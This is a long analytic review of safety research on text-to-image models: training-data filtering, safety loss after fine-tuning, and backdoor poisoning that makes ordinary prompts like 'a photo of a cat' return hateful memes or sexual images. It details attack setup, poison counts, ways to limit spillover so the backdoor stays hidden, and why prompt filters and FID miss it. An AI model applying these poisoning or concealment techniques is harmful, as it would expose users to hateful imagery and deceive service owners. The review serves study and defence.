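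Contaminated training data increases some kinds of unsafe output more than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection, but raising contamination from 0% to 9.6% increased weapon images in the output by only 0.8 percentage points. Nudity made up 27.9% and rose by 2.4 points. Hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with contamination. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs training images of nudity or wounds to generate them well, while hateful scenes depend more on how the text combines ordinary things. If so, filtering the training data will be least effective against the hateful images that image checkers also tend to miss.

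### The unsafe output that filtering leaves behind

The model trained without flagged images still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, or 18.3% on adversarial prompts alone. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only the images that all four classifiers classified as safe, which removed another 14.7% of the set. The rate of unsafe output fell to 13.6%.

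They also considered whether the remaining unsafe output came from training on images made by other AI models. Training on 1.5 million real web photographs, filtered with LlavaGuard, raised the rate to 23.1%.

The difference between 16.6% and 13.6% may be partly due to chance. To measure chance variation, the researchers trained five models on the set without flagged images, changing only the random starting point, and tested each with five different sets of random noise. The 25 results ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and averaged 17.7%, compared with an average of 21.8% for the original collection. It is therefore reasonably certain that ordinary filtering helps and that a floor exists, but less certain how much the stricter filter adds.

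Friedrich and colleagues changed their explanation of the floor. In the first version of the paper, they attributed it to the text encoder, which other developers had trained on web text and which stayed fixed throughout the experiment. They had some evidence for this. When they replaced the encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to drop unsafe associations, the rate fell to 9.6%. Standard CLIP gave 14.7%, so about 5 points of the improvement came from the safety retraining and the rest from the switch to CLIP.

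For the revised version, they looked for the direction that separates the embeddings of unsafe prompts from those of safe ones, and removed it during image generation. The unsafe rate did not fall (15.6% before, 16.8% after). This rules out only one simple way the encoder could contribute to the problem. Still, SafeCLIP had also left some unsafe images, and the researchers now think that these remaining images come mainly from the denoising network, which can combine safe concepts it has learned into an unsafe image.

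Other studies make this plausible. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that combined two things that are harmless separately but suggest something harmful together. FLUX.1 drew both things for 99.35% of the prompts and avoided the harmful meaning for only 1.57%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided it for 58.54%, largely because it often failed to draw one of the two things. When it drew both, it avoided the harmful meaning only 14.67% of the time.

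*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) examined a proposal to keep pictures of children out of training data so that a model could not combine them with adult sexual content. The study used a harmless combination as a stand-in for the illegal one. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures the filter was supposed to remove. Models trained on the filtered data could still produce the harmless combination within a dozen prompts.

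If models get better at combining concepts as they improve, newer models should produce unsafe images more often. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on their mostly adversarial prompts, and the unsafe rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The models' makers also used different data and safety policies, so the trend has several possible causes. Making PRX three times larger didn't raise its rate (16.3%, compared with 16.6%), which suggests that size alone is not responsible.

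### Fine-tuning on entirely safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, for instance to make its images more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers had judged safe, and every model became less safe. The rate for the model trained on no flagged images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. This 8.7-point rise was the largest among the four models trained on about 8 million images, but the model was still safer than the one trained on 9.6% unsafe images, whose rate rose from 26.4% to 32.2%. The rate for the model with SafeCLIP rose by a similar amount (9.4 points), but that model remained the safest.

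*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had already reported this kind of erosion in language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, after fine-tuning on ordinary helpful data, and Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) had found it in image models in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. They fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion trained to suppress nudity on pictures of Pokémon, and the share of images that a detector classified as unsafe rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. When both the safety training and the fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that stores changes in a small add-on, the share rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When only the fine-tuning used LoRA, the share barely changed.

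Images generated at intervals during fine-tuning showed that nudity returned before the model had learned the Pokémon style. Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning first undoes the model's safety training and only then teaches it the new material. They found something similar in FLUX.1, which rarely drew an artist's signature even when prompted to. Fine-tuning raised the share of images with signatures from 3% to 25%, although the Pokémon images contained none. The model already knew how to draw signatures, and fine-tuning made it use that ability more often. Their remedy is to keep the safety training in a separate add-on, remove it during fine-tuning and put it back afterward.

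This explanation doesn't fully account for what happened to PRX, which had no safety training to undo. Its developers had only left the flagged images out of its training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning on attractive images makes a model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so classifiers recognize more of the unsafe ones. If they are right, part of the 8.7 points comes from unsafe content that the model already generated, but not clearly enough for classifiers to recognize.

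Whatever the cause, the usual quality checks would not reveal the problem. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned eleven versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each altered by a different safety method, on harmless pictures. Picture quality improved in all eleven, but safety scores after fine-tuning ranged from 0.15 to 0.98, where 1 is best. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) also found that unsafe content partly returned in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, in a test of only a few dozen images.

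A service owner who fine-tunes a downloaded model should therefore test it again with adversarial prompts. A drop in safety alone is not evidence of tampering. The 8.7-point rise was measured with a test in which nine out of ten prompts were adversarial, so it doesn't show that ordinary users would see more unsafe images.

### How far the findings reach

The training experiments used only one family of models and a few sizes of training set. Some developers finish training by rewarding a model for pictures people prefer, but Friedrich and colleagues did not test such methods.

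"Unsafe" here means that a classifier flagged the picture. For the model trained on no flagged images, the four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of its pictures, so this minimum rate depends heavily on the classifier. The classifiers agreed much better on how the models ranked, and all four gave that model the lowest rate. LlavaGuard both selected the unsafe training images and produced the main results, and four of the paper's five authors had helped to develop it. Alam and colleagues checked LlavaGuard, combined with a nudity detector, against the majority view of three people on 250 images. The combination wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. These classifications are not a legal standard, and the researchers did not train or test on illegal images.

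Several of the researchers also have links to companies with an interest in the results. Felix Friedrich, the first author, works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the computing power. Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting are affiliated with Lab1141, a collaboration with the German AI company Aleph Alpha that supported the work. Three months before the experiment, Black Forest Labs told customers in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it filters its training data, partly to stop users from combining lawful elements into an unlawful picture. The finding that filtering works without reducing image quality suits such a company, but the findings that much unsafe output remains after filtering and that newer models are less safe do not. The team has released its models, pictures and classifier labels on request, so other researchers can check the results.

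## Poisoning a model so that an ordinary prompt gives a hateful image

Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on a dataset containing 96,000 unsafe images, and safe prompts led to unsafe images only about 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on hateful images, at most 50 and sometimes just five, all with the same innocent caption. The model then returned hateful images when someone asked for a photo of a cat.

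### The attacker's position

In Wu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker supplies the model, either by offering it as a public download or by fine-tuning it for a paying client. Neither would look odd, because people have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw anime characters and medical images, and many who want such a model lack the computing power to make it themselves.

The attacker has full control over the fine-tuning, but after handing over the model, they don't write the prompts and can't change any filters or checkers that the service owner adds. They can only pick a phrase that people are likely to type and wait for someone to use it. Wu and colleagues did not survey which phrases people type, so they give no estimate of how many users a planted response would reach.

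Someone who could only post mislabeled pictures online, hoping that a developer would collect them, would be in a weaker position. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of attacks on a later stage of training, notes that poisoned data is easier to detect and filter out when the text and image don't match. Such filtering doesn't help the victims Wu and colleagues have in mind, because the attacker keeps the training data and the service owner receives only the finished model.

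The attacker wants the model to return images very similar to a chosen hateful meme when it gets the targeted prompt, and to behave normally for every other prompt. Normal behavior keeps the attack hidden, since a service owner who tried a few prompts and saw hateful pictures would discard the model. The two goals conflict because poisoning the model with more hateful images strengthens its response to the targeted prompt, but also spreads that response to other prompts and lowers the quality of the model's pictures in general.

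### How an innocent caption takes on a new meaning

A diffusion model learns from pairs of pictures and captions. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the denoising network has to work out what noise the program added, given the spoiled picture and the embedding of the caption. The program then adjusts the network to reduce its error, which is the average over all training pairs of

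‖ added noise − Denoiser( noisy picture, Encoder(caption) ) ‖²

The network predicts images better if it has learned what pictures with a given caption usually look like. After it has trained on many photographs of cats, the embedding of "a photo of a cat" steers it toward fur, ears and whiskers.

Fine-tuning repeats this procedure with new pairs of images and captions. In the pairs that Wu and colleagues prepared, every image captioned "a photo of a cat" was a hateful meme, and no image showed a real cat. The model had learned to associate that caption with real cats, so its predictions were inaccurate, and each correction moved them toward the meme.

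People use fine-tuning because it can teach a model something new from a few pictures. With a method called DreamBooth, a user can teach a model what their own dog looks like and then ask for pictures of that dog in other places. DreamBooth ties the dog to a special token that has no prior meaning, whereas Wu and colleagues tied their memes to words the model already understood, so the new meaning had to displace an old one. Their goal was less demanding, though, because an attacker only needs pictures that share the meme's main features, while DreamBooth has to reproduce one particular dog.

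### The experiment

Wu and colleagues chose four hateful memes: Pepe the Frog, the antisemitic caricature known as the Happy Merchant, and two called Porky and Sheeeit. For each one, they searched an archive of posts from 4chan for very similar images and drew 50 at random. They gave all of these images one caption, which named either a cat or a dog, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them. Then they generated 100 images with each fine-tuned model, using the targeted prompt.

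To measure success, they compared those pictures with the original meme. An image encoder called BLIP turned every picture into an embedding, and they averaged the cosine similarity between each generated picture and the meme:

similarity = (1/*m*) × Σ cos( *E*(generated picture *k*), *E*(meme) ), for *k* = 1 to *m*

Here *E* is the image encoder and *m* is the number of pictures. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Wu and colleagues report it as a percentage, but it is not the percentage of pictures that show the meme.

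As supporting measures, they also used the similarity between the pictures and the prompt's text, and how often an automatic classifier recognized the animal that the prompt named. If the attack works, both should fall as the similarity to the meme rises, and both did fall as the number of hateful images grew.

### From five images to fifty

With the cat prompt and five poisoning images, the similarity was 77.31% for the Happy Merchant and 52.85% for Pepe the Frog. The sample pictures match this gap. After five images of Pepe, the model still drew some real cats and some cats in a cartoon style. After 50, the ears and whiskers had almost disappeared, and the frog's red lips stood out.

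The gains shrank as the poisoning sets grew. For the Happy Merchant, similarity never rose above 81.34%, so using up to 50 images instead of five added at most about four points. Wu and colleagues did not mind this, since they weren't trying to copy the meme exactly.

They concluded that five images were enough in some cases and that 20 were enough for all four memes and both animals. They used 20 in most of their later tests to balance a strong planted response against damage to the rest of the model. But they set no similarity score at which an attack counts as successful, so their conclusion rests partly on how the sample pictures looked to them.

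Wu and colleagues suspect that some memes need more images because Stable Diffusion learns some visual features more easily than others, but they did not investigate this. Another of their tests suggests that the caption also matters. They replaced the ordinary animal caption with one that already came close to describing the meme, and again fine-tuned on five images. For Pepe the Frog, the similarity was 84.86%, compared with 49.32% for the dog caption.

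This fits the account of fine-tuning above, since the model has less to unlearn when the caption already leads to something like the meme. But the attacker has fewer captions to choose from, and the method is useful only if many people happen to type such a caption. Part of the 35-point gain may not come from the poisoning, because an unaltered model given that caption would already draw something closer to Pepe than a photograph of a dog is. Wu and colleagues don't report how close.

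### What a similarity of 80% means

The main results have the same gap. Wu and colleagues do not report how similar an unaltered model's pictures of cats are to each meme, so readers can't tell how much poisoning raised the similarity. The baseline would not be zero in practice, because the encoder finds some similarity between almost any two pictures.

In another part of their work, Wu and colleagues compared the unaltered model's pictures with each other, which gives some reference points. The figures below for the unaltered model are from their conference slides. Their paper puts the similarity of cats and trucks slightly lower, at 60.49%.

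| Pictures compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Unaltered model: cats with other cats | 86.67% |
| Unaltered model: cats with dogs | 74.57% |
| Unaltered model: cats with airplanes | 66.72% |
| Unaltered model: cats with trucks | 62.23% |
| Cat prompt after five poisoned images, with the Happy Merchant | 77.31% |
| Cat prompt after five poisoned images, with Pepe the Frog | 52.85% |

Pictures of cats and trucks have little in common beyond being generated from similar prompts, yet their similarity is above 60%. Pictures generated from the same prompt reach only about 87%. A similarity of 81% to a meme is therefore close to the highest value one could expect, and is a stronger result than it may seem when compared with 100%.

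The comparison is rough because it compares photographs with photographs in one case and cartoons with a cartoon in the other. The starting point probably also differs from meme to meme. For Pepe the Frog, it is probably around 50% or lower, since the model poisoned with five images scored 52.85% for cats and 49.32% for dogs while it was still drawing some real animals. If so, the five images of Pepe barely changed the score. For the Happy Merchant, the starting point is unknown, but the model had almost certainly changed, since the sample pictures show versions of the caricature when it was asked for a cat.

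An average also doesn't show how much the pictures vary. A score of 65% could mean that all 100 pictures vaguely resembled the meme, or that half were close copies at 85% and half were ordinary cats at 45%. In the second case, about half of users would get a hateful image, while in the first perhaps nobody would recognize one. A service owner needs to know the share of pictures in which a person would see the meme, which Wu and colleagues did not measure.

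Only the researchers judged the pictures. The paper shows four randomly chosen pictures for each model, and the researchers relied on the encoder to assess the rest. The encoder had also helped to select the hateful images for the fine-tuning, so the attack and its evaluation depend on the same measure of resemblance to the meme. This matters more for hateful memes than for a picture of a truck. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that people agree much less about hateful images than about violent or sexual ones, and an embedding cannot settle whether a half-formed caricature would offend the people it attacks.

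### Reworded prompts, other versions and sexual images

A planted response would do little harm if only one exact prompt triggered it. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the fine-tuning caption fixed and tested three wordings of the request, such as "a picture of" in place of "a photo of". The similarity stayed between 80.50% and 82.05%. They also repeated the attack on three versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.5 to 2.1, and got between 79.70% and 82.37%. Both tests used a variant of the attack that they designed to limit spillover, so an attacker can try to limit spillover and still get these results.

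Version 1.5 uses a smaller CLIP text encoder than version 2, so the attack does not depend on a quirk of one encoder. But the three versions are otherwise very similar, and each has only one text encoder.

Each prompt also named only one thing, whereas people who use image generators often describe a setting, a style and several objects at once. In a longer prompt, "cat" would be one word among many, and the embedding of the whole text could be some distance from that of the targeted prompt. The poisoning might then have less effect, or the meme might appear as one part of a larger scene. Wu and colleagues did not test such prompts.

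For sexual content, they linked pictures of naked women to the cat prompt, and the altered model returned such pictures while still drawing dogs for the dog prompt. They present only a random selection of pictures, without scores, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

The result is still notable because Stable Diffusion 2's developers had filtered sexual images out of its training data. This filtering cannot stop an attacker who supplies the missing images.

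### Newer models

Wu and colleagues first released their paper in October 2023 and revised it in February 2025, but the newest model they altered dates from 2022. Similarly, *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) reports that most earlier work on backdoors in image models concentrated on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that the newer FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 remained largely unexplored.

Among the newer models, FLUX has two text encoders and Stable Diffusion 3 has three, so if an attacker corrupts one, the others still represent the prompt correctly. Corrupting one encoder can still be enough to change the image, however. *Tuning Just Enough* cites an earlier attack on FLUX, called TWIST, that altered a single encoder and made the model draw a cat instead of a dog. The study itself evaluates backdoors in the three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.

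These attacks corrupt a text encoder, while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on mismatched pictures and captions. If the difficulty depends on how much a model must unlearn about a caption, making it confuse two animals is also easier than teaching it a caricature. The evidence from FLUX therefore makes it plausible, but does not establish, that a current model could be poisoned to return a hateful image for an ordinary prompt.

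The closest thing to a replication is *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which came out in the same month as the original. *Nightshade* poisoned three released models by pairing everyday words with wrong but harmless pictures, such as cats in place of dogs. The models were Stable Diffusion 2, the larger SDXL, and DeepFloyd, which other developers had built. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Shan and colleagues had people judge the results, and they also used an automatic classifier.

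None of these studies combines a hateful image, an everyday caption and one of the newer models, and none covers the multimodal language models that many services now use to make images. Wu and colleagues infer that closed diffusion models are vulnerable too from how those models work. Other researchers could test at least the open models, since the code for the experiment is public and the sets of memes are available on request.

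### Twenty targeted images and 96,000 scattered ones

About 20 targeted images changed the response to an ordinary prompt, while 96,000 scattered unsafe images in the earlier experiment had not.

| | Targeted images | Scattered images |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wu and colleagues | Friedrich and colleagues |
| Unsafe images | 5 to 50 | 96,000 |
| Other images in the same training | None in the basic attack | About 7.8 million |
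| Captions of the unsafe images | One innocent phrase for all of them | Captions that mostly came with the images |
| Kind of training | Fine-tuning of a finished model | Training from scratch |
| Effect on ordinary prompts | The targeted prompt returned the meme | About 1% unsafe, the same as without the unsafe images |
| How the researchers measured it | Similarity to one meme | Share of pictures that a classifier flagged |

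What matters to a prompt is the set of images that the model has learned to connect with it. For any caption, that can be written as a share:

harmful share for a caption = harmful images with that caption ÷ all images with that caption

In the basic attack, the harmful share for "a photo of a cat" was 100%, since all of the pictures with that caption were memes. In the large collection, the share was probably close to zero, since unsafe images usually come with captions that describe them. It would have stayed close to zero even with ten times as many such images.

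Modern training methods tend to keep unsafe images together with unsafe words. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago note that vision-language models write the detailed captions in today's training sets. Google's Gemini, for example, had rewritten the captions in one of the three collections that Friedrich and colleagues used. A model captioning a violent picture will usually mention the violence, so a hateful picture rarely gets an innocent caption by accident. Someone who wants that pairing has to write the captions themselves or fool the model that writes them. The Chicago study examines the second method.

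Two other studies support the idea that concentration matters. Shan and colleagues point out that only a small part of a training set concerns any one concept, and an attacker has to outweigh only that part. Conventional poisoning, by contrast, seems to need bad examples amounting to almost 20% of the training set, which is infeasible when the set has billions of images. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which describes how to make a model add a company's logo to its pictures, builds on the same observation. The attack can work without tying the logo to any words, but it needs a smaller share of poisoned images if the logo appears only in pictures whose captions mention a particular kind of object, because fewer clean images then interfere.

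Shan and colleagues also measured how many mislabeled images an attacker needs when the training set includes clean images of the same concept. They trained a model from scratch on a set with an average of 2,260 clean images for each concept under attack. Adding 500 mislabeled images corrupted the concept in 82% of cases according to people and 77% according to the classifier. Those 500 images were a tiny part of the whole set but about 18% of the images for the concept, so the old figure of nearly 20% holds up fairly well here if one counts only images of the concept.

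They then continued training the three released models, which had already been trained on nearly a million clean images for each concept. It took about 750 mislabeled images to reach 85%. By altering the pictures in ways people cannot see, they cut the number to fewer than 100 for SDXL. An attacker whose images compete with clean ones still needs more than the 20 that sufficed when the attacker chose all the data.

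This is why the two numbers are not directly comparable. The figure of 20 comes from fine-tuning a finished model, which trained repeatedly on the same few pictures with no cat images to counteract them. The figure of 96,000 comes from training from scratch, where millions of other images shaped the model at the same time. In that larger collection, the 20 memes would make up about one image in 400,000. If 8,000 other images in the collection showed cats, the memes would be about 0.25% of the images for the concept, far below the 18% in the *Nightshade* experiment, and the cat prompt would most likely still return cats.

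When an attacker poisons an everyday prompt such as "a photo of a cat", the poisoned images compete with ordinary pictures of cats in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, though 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. But the trigger was a string that ordinary text does not contain, so every example of it was poisoned, however large the training set grew. The result therefore doesn't show that a small, fixed number of samples would be enough to poison an everyday prompt.

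The two experiments don't settle how the two kinds of data compare, because Wu and colleagues did not train a model from scratch, and Friedrich and colleagues did not deliberately give unsafe images innocent captions. Friedrich and colleagues' test with 1,000 safe prompts could also easily have missed a targeted attack. Even if one of those prompts had been the targeted one, the attack would have added at most one unsafe image to a count that already ranged from 5 to 15 across their seven models.

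## How a planted response spreads to other prompts

Wu and colleagues altered a model so that the prompt "a photo of a cat" produced a hateful meme. When they asked the same model for a dog, they got pictures that resembled the meme. They call this a side effect. It is also called spillover, the spread of a planted response to prompts that the attacker did not target.

After the researchers tied 20 images of the Happy Merchant meme to the cat prompt, pictures of dogs resembled the meme. Cats and dogs are both animals, which might have explained the spread, so the researchers also asked for a truck and an airplane, and those pictures resembled the meme too. Tying the meme to dogs also changed the pictures of cats.

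Fine-tuning is likely to spread a planted response to other prompts because every prompt goes through the same denoising network, and each training update changes weights used for all of them. The embeddings of "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" are close, so changing the response to one will usually change the response to the other. In the basic attack every training picture was a meme, so there were no pictures of real dogs or trucks to correct the network's other responses as they shifted.

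### Measuring how similar two prompts are

To work out why some prompts suffered more than others, Wu and colleagues needed a measure of how similar two prompts are to the model. They could have compared the text embeddings. Instead they compared the pictures that the unaltered model makes for each prompt. They generated 100 pictures per prompt and averaged the cosine similarity of the pictures' BLIP embeddings, *E*, over all 10,000 pairs:

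conceptual similarity( *p*, *q* ) = (1/10,000) × Σ cos( *E*(picture *i* for *p*), *E*(picture *j* for *q*) ), for every *i* and *j* from 1 to 100

Over five runs, dogs had the highest average score against cats and trucks the lowest, at 60.49%. The spillover followed the same order, with the altered model's dogs resembling the meme most and its trucks least.

Wu and colleagues conclude that conceptual similarity is an important cause of spillover. Their evidence is limited to how three untargeted prompts ranked by spillover, tested once with cats as the target and once with dogs. The prompts also share the words "a photo of a" with the poisoned caption, which could explain some of the spread to trucks. Since even trucks scored above 60%, the results don't show how different a prompt has to be before spillover stops.

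### Where the spread stops

Shan and colleagues tested many more concepts with *Nightshade*, which they built to help artists and publishers deter companies from training on their work without permission. The spread to related prompts helps with this, because a company can't avoid the damage by replacing "dog" with "big puppy".

They poisoned single concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100, 200 or 300 images, then prompted the model for about 2,000 other concepts. They sorted these by the distance between their text embeddings and that of the poisoned concept. They counted concepts less than 4.8 apart as related, a threshold they took from the distances between synonyms. The percentages below are the share of images that an automatic classifier did not recognize as matching the prompt.

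| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts (average) | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Unpoisoned models also failed this test up to 8% of the time, so the bottom row shows no effect. Poisoning "dog" also ruined the output for "puppy" and "husky" but did not affect most of the vocabulary. Adding more poisoned images strengthened the spread to concepts at middle distances but did not extend it to distant ones.

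The training data probably explains much of why the trucks changed in the other experiment. Shan and colleagues mixed their poisoned images with tens of thousands of clean ones, which kept correcting the model's other responses. The two teams also measured different things. A truck drawn partly in the style of a cartoon may resemble a meme more than it should, but a classifier may still label it a truck.

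Distance between text embeddings doesn't always predict whether a planted response will spread. "Fantasy art" and "a dragon" have distant embeddings, though people often use them together. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, while pictures in the style of Van Gogh stayed normal.

They repeated this with 195 artists and the 28 styles those artists are known for. With 200 poisoned images for a style, prompts that named only an artist failed between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. Poisoning "cubism" therefore also poisons "a painting by Picasso". This favors measuring the similarity of prompts by their pictures, since a Picasso looks like a cubist painting however far apart the words are. Neither team compared the two measures.

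### FID as a warning sign

Spillover can also show up in FID, a routine test of picture quality. An image-recognition network turns every real and generated picture into a list of numbers, and the score compares the two sets of lists:

FID = ‖ *μ*₁ − *μ*₂ ‖² + Tr( *Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½ )

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the averages for the real and the generated pictures, the matrices *Σ*₁ and *Σ*₂ record how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The score pools all the pictures, so one bad picture among thousands hardly changes it. A large rise means that pictures changed for many prompts.

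Wu and colleagues drew 2,000 captions at random from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and generated one picture for each. The unaltered model's pictures scored 40.404 when compared with the original photographs. The table gives the scores after they altered the model by pairing 20 images of a meme with the cat prompt.

| Meme | FID after poisoning | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Merchant | 91.853 | 51.449 |
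| Pepe the Frog | 46.665 | 6.261 |
| Porky | 46.277 | 5.873 |
| Sheeeit | 44.404 | 4.000 |

The rises given here are differences between the reported scores. Wu and colleagues print rises of 51.179 for the Happy Merchant and 8.573 for Porky, which don't match their own scores. Some of the captions probably mention cats, but too few to explain a score that more than doubled. FID also rose to 84.680 when they tied the Happy Merchant to dogs. Since the captions describe many kinds of everyday scenes, the damage clearly went beyond prompts worded like the poisoned one, though FID can't show whether the changed images looked like the meme.

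The rise in FID is a much weaker warning for the other three memes. Wu and colleagues don't report how much FID varies between runs, so it is hard to know whether a service owner should worry about a rise of four points. A normal-looking FID doesn't rule out spillover either. In a variant of the attack with only five images, FID rose by just 2.989 for Pepe the Frog, yet other prompts still produced pictures with the frog's big red lips.

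Larger poisoning sets make the attack easier to notice, often with little gain in resemblance to the meme. In Wu and colleagues' example, FID rose from 46.80 with 5 images to 160.26 with 50.

Shan and colleagues saw a similar decline when they poisoned many concepts at once, with 100 images for each. FID for Stable Diffusion XL rose from 15.0 to 28.5 with 100 poisoned concepts and to 47.4 with 500, close to the 49.4 of a model that outputs random noise. With 500, even "a person" and "a painting", which nobody had targeted, produced something like noise. These scores come from 20,000 captions and aren't directly comparable with the scores from 2,000, partly because FID tends to be higher when it is computed from fewer images.

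A service owner can learn little from a single FID score without the score of the unaltered model on the same captions and the same number of pictures, and may not know exactly which model the supplier started from. Legitimate fine-tuning can also raise FID. For example, a model trained to draw anime will score badly against photographs.

An attacker can also limit the spread by adding a little clean data. Wu and colleagues found that this brought FID for the Happy Merchant down to 49.375 and weakened the planted response only slightly. This failed in one configuration, where the pictures of dogs still scored 80.16% for similarity to the meme, almost as high as the 81.19% for cats. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean, contrasting examples could even strengthen poisoning in two small language models.

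Other kinds of poisoning leave overall scores almost unchanged from the start. After the attack in *The Alignment Illusion*, two standard scores on general prompts, one for how well images match the text and one for how appealing they are, stayed within 0.6% of their previous values. On prompts containing the trigger phrases, which a tester would have to know, FID rose by 20.9% for Stable Diffusion XL and 18.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

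### Damage around a backdoor in the text encoder

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied how a backdoor affects prompts that don't contain its trigger. They applied the attack from *Rickrolling the Artist*, which alters only the text encoder, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. In separate versions, the trigger made pictures black-and-white, blurred them or added a dog.

For each style, they wrote 120 prompts related to the target and 120 unrelated ones, none with the trigger. The related prompts combined 20 subjects, such as a city or a robot, with six ways of asking for the style, such as "grayscale photo". The unrelated ones had the same subjects and neutral words such as "studio photo". For the dog version, the related prompts named breeds and synonyms. Chen and Zhu then measured how far the attack had moved each prompt's embedding:

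drift( *p* ) = 1 − cos( Encoder before(*p*), Encoder after(*p*) )

On average, related prompts drifted 9.43 times as much as unrelated ones for black-and-white, 3.17 times as much for blur and 1.50 times as much for the dog.

Drift in the embeddings matters to users only if the pictures also change. In one example, the altered model produced a color picture for the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat." Prompts that properly asked for black-and-white stopped getting it, whereas in the meme case, untargeted prompts took on the planted response. Both kinds of damage cluster around a concept involved in the attack, and a tester could notice either one without knowing the trigger.

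Chen and Zhu also used an unaltered copy of CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt before and after the attack. In the black-and-white attack, scores fell significantly more for related prompts than for unrelated ones (*t* = −3.61, *p* < 0.001), and the loss reached 0.10, about a third of the usual score. In the dog attack, the losses for related and unrelated prompts did not differ significantly (*t* = 0.21, *p* = 0.83).

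They argue that the dog attack still did hidden damage to the worst-affected prompts. At the 10% mark, related prompts lost more than unrelated ones (0.0185 compared with 0.0126). But at the 1% mark, unrelated prompts lost slightly more (0.0423 compared with 0.0415), so the evidence for hidden damage is weak.

Styles seem more vulnerable than objects. Shan and colleagues also found styles easier to corrupt, probably because a style covers the whole picture and an object only part of it. A meme has a drawing style as well as a subject, which may help it spread to prompts for trucks and airplanes, but none of these studies tested that.

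Chen and Zhu explain the damage geometrically. Write Δ(*p*) for the shift that the attack causes in the embedding of prompt *p*. For a prompt a small step *δ* away from the target *p*₀,

Δ( *p*₀ + *δ* ) ≈ Δ( *p*₀ ) + *J* *δ*

where the matrix *J* describes how quickly the shift changes from one prompt to the next. The attacker trains the encoder to do two things at once, to pull prompts with the trigger toward the target and to keep clean prompts where they were. The target itself therefore moves little, and the region around it has to stretch. As this account predicts, the shift changed faster from prompt to prompt among black-and-white prompts than among neutral ones.

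Two further results fit Chen and Zhu's account. In an image classifier with a backdoor built around the lorikeet, a kind of parrot, pictures of other birds shifted slightly more than pictures of lorikeets. A lighter attack on Stable Diffusion, which learned an embedding for one new word and left the rest of the encoder unchanged, did very little harm to nearby prompts. This supports the idea that damage spreads through weights that many prompts share. Chen and Zhu did not study attacks on the denoising network, so their account may not carry over to the model that drew memes for cats.

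Their work also suggests why earlier studies of such backdoors reported so little harm to clean prompts. The usual test averages over thousands of general captions, and on that test the same attack lowered the match between picture and prompt only from about 0.30 to 0.28. If 1 caption in 100 asked for the damaged style and each of their scores fell by 0.10, the average would fall by 0.001. FID pools its pictures similarly, so a planted response that spreads to only a narrow range of prompts can seriously damage pictures of one subject and leave the overall score looking normal.

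## Why a planted response is harder to detect

Spillover makes a planted response easier for a tester to notice. Suppose an attacker has kept it small, so that a model returns a hateful meme for "a photo of a cat" and draws everything else normally. A service owner downloads the model, adds the usual safeguards and opens it to the public, and a user asks for a cat. Wu and colleagues argue that the owner will have trouble noticing anything wrong, and they are right about some of the safeguards.

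### Ordinary words from an ordinary user

The prompt filter measures how close a request is to a list of unsafe prompts. A request for a cat is far from all of them, so it passes. A filter strict enough to block it would also block almost every other request. The owner could add the cat prompt to the list after learning that it is the targeted one, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is hard to learn before harmful pictures appear.

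A language model that checks requests against a policy has the same difficulty, because the text breaks no rule. Yang and colleagues' tests of commercial image editors suggest that such systems rely heavily on a request's text.

The user's account doesn't help with detection either. Someone who keeps rewording a hateful request may leave a series of similar prompts and refusals, but the victim of a planted response sends one ordinary request, such as for a picture of a cat, and gets one image. The attacker may never have used the service, and can be traced only through whoever supplied the model.

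### Scores that average over thousands of prompts

The owner might check image quality with FID before opening the service. Wu and colleagues report the scores below for the versions of the attack that limit spillover. The unaltered model scored 40.404 on the same 2,000 captions.

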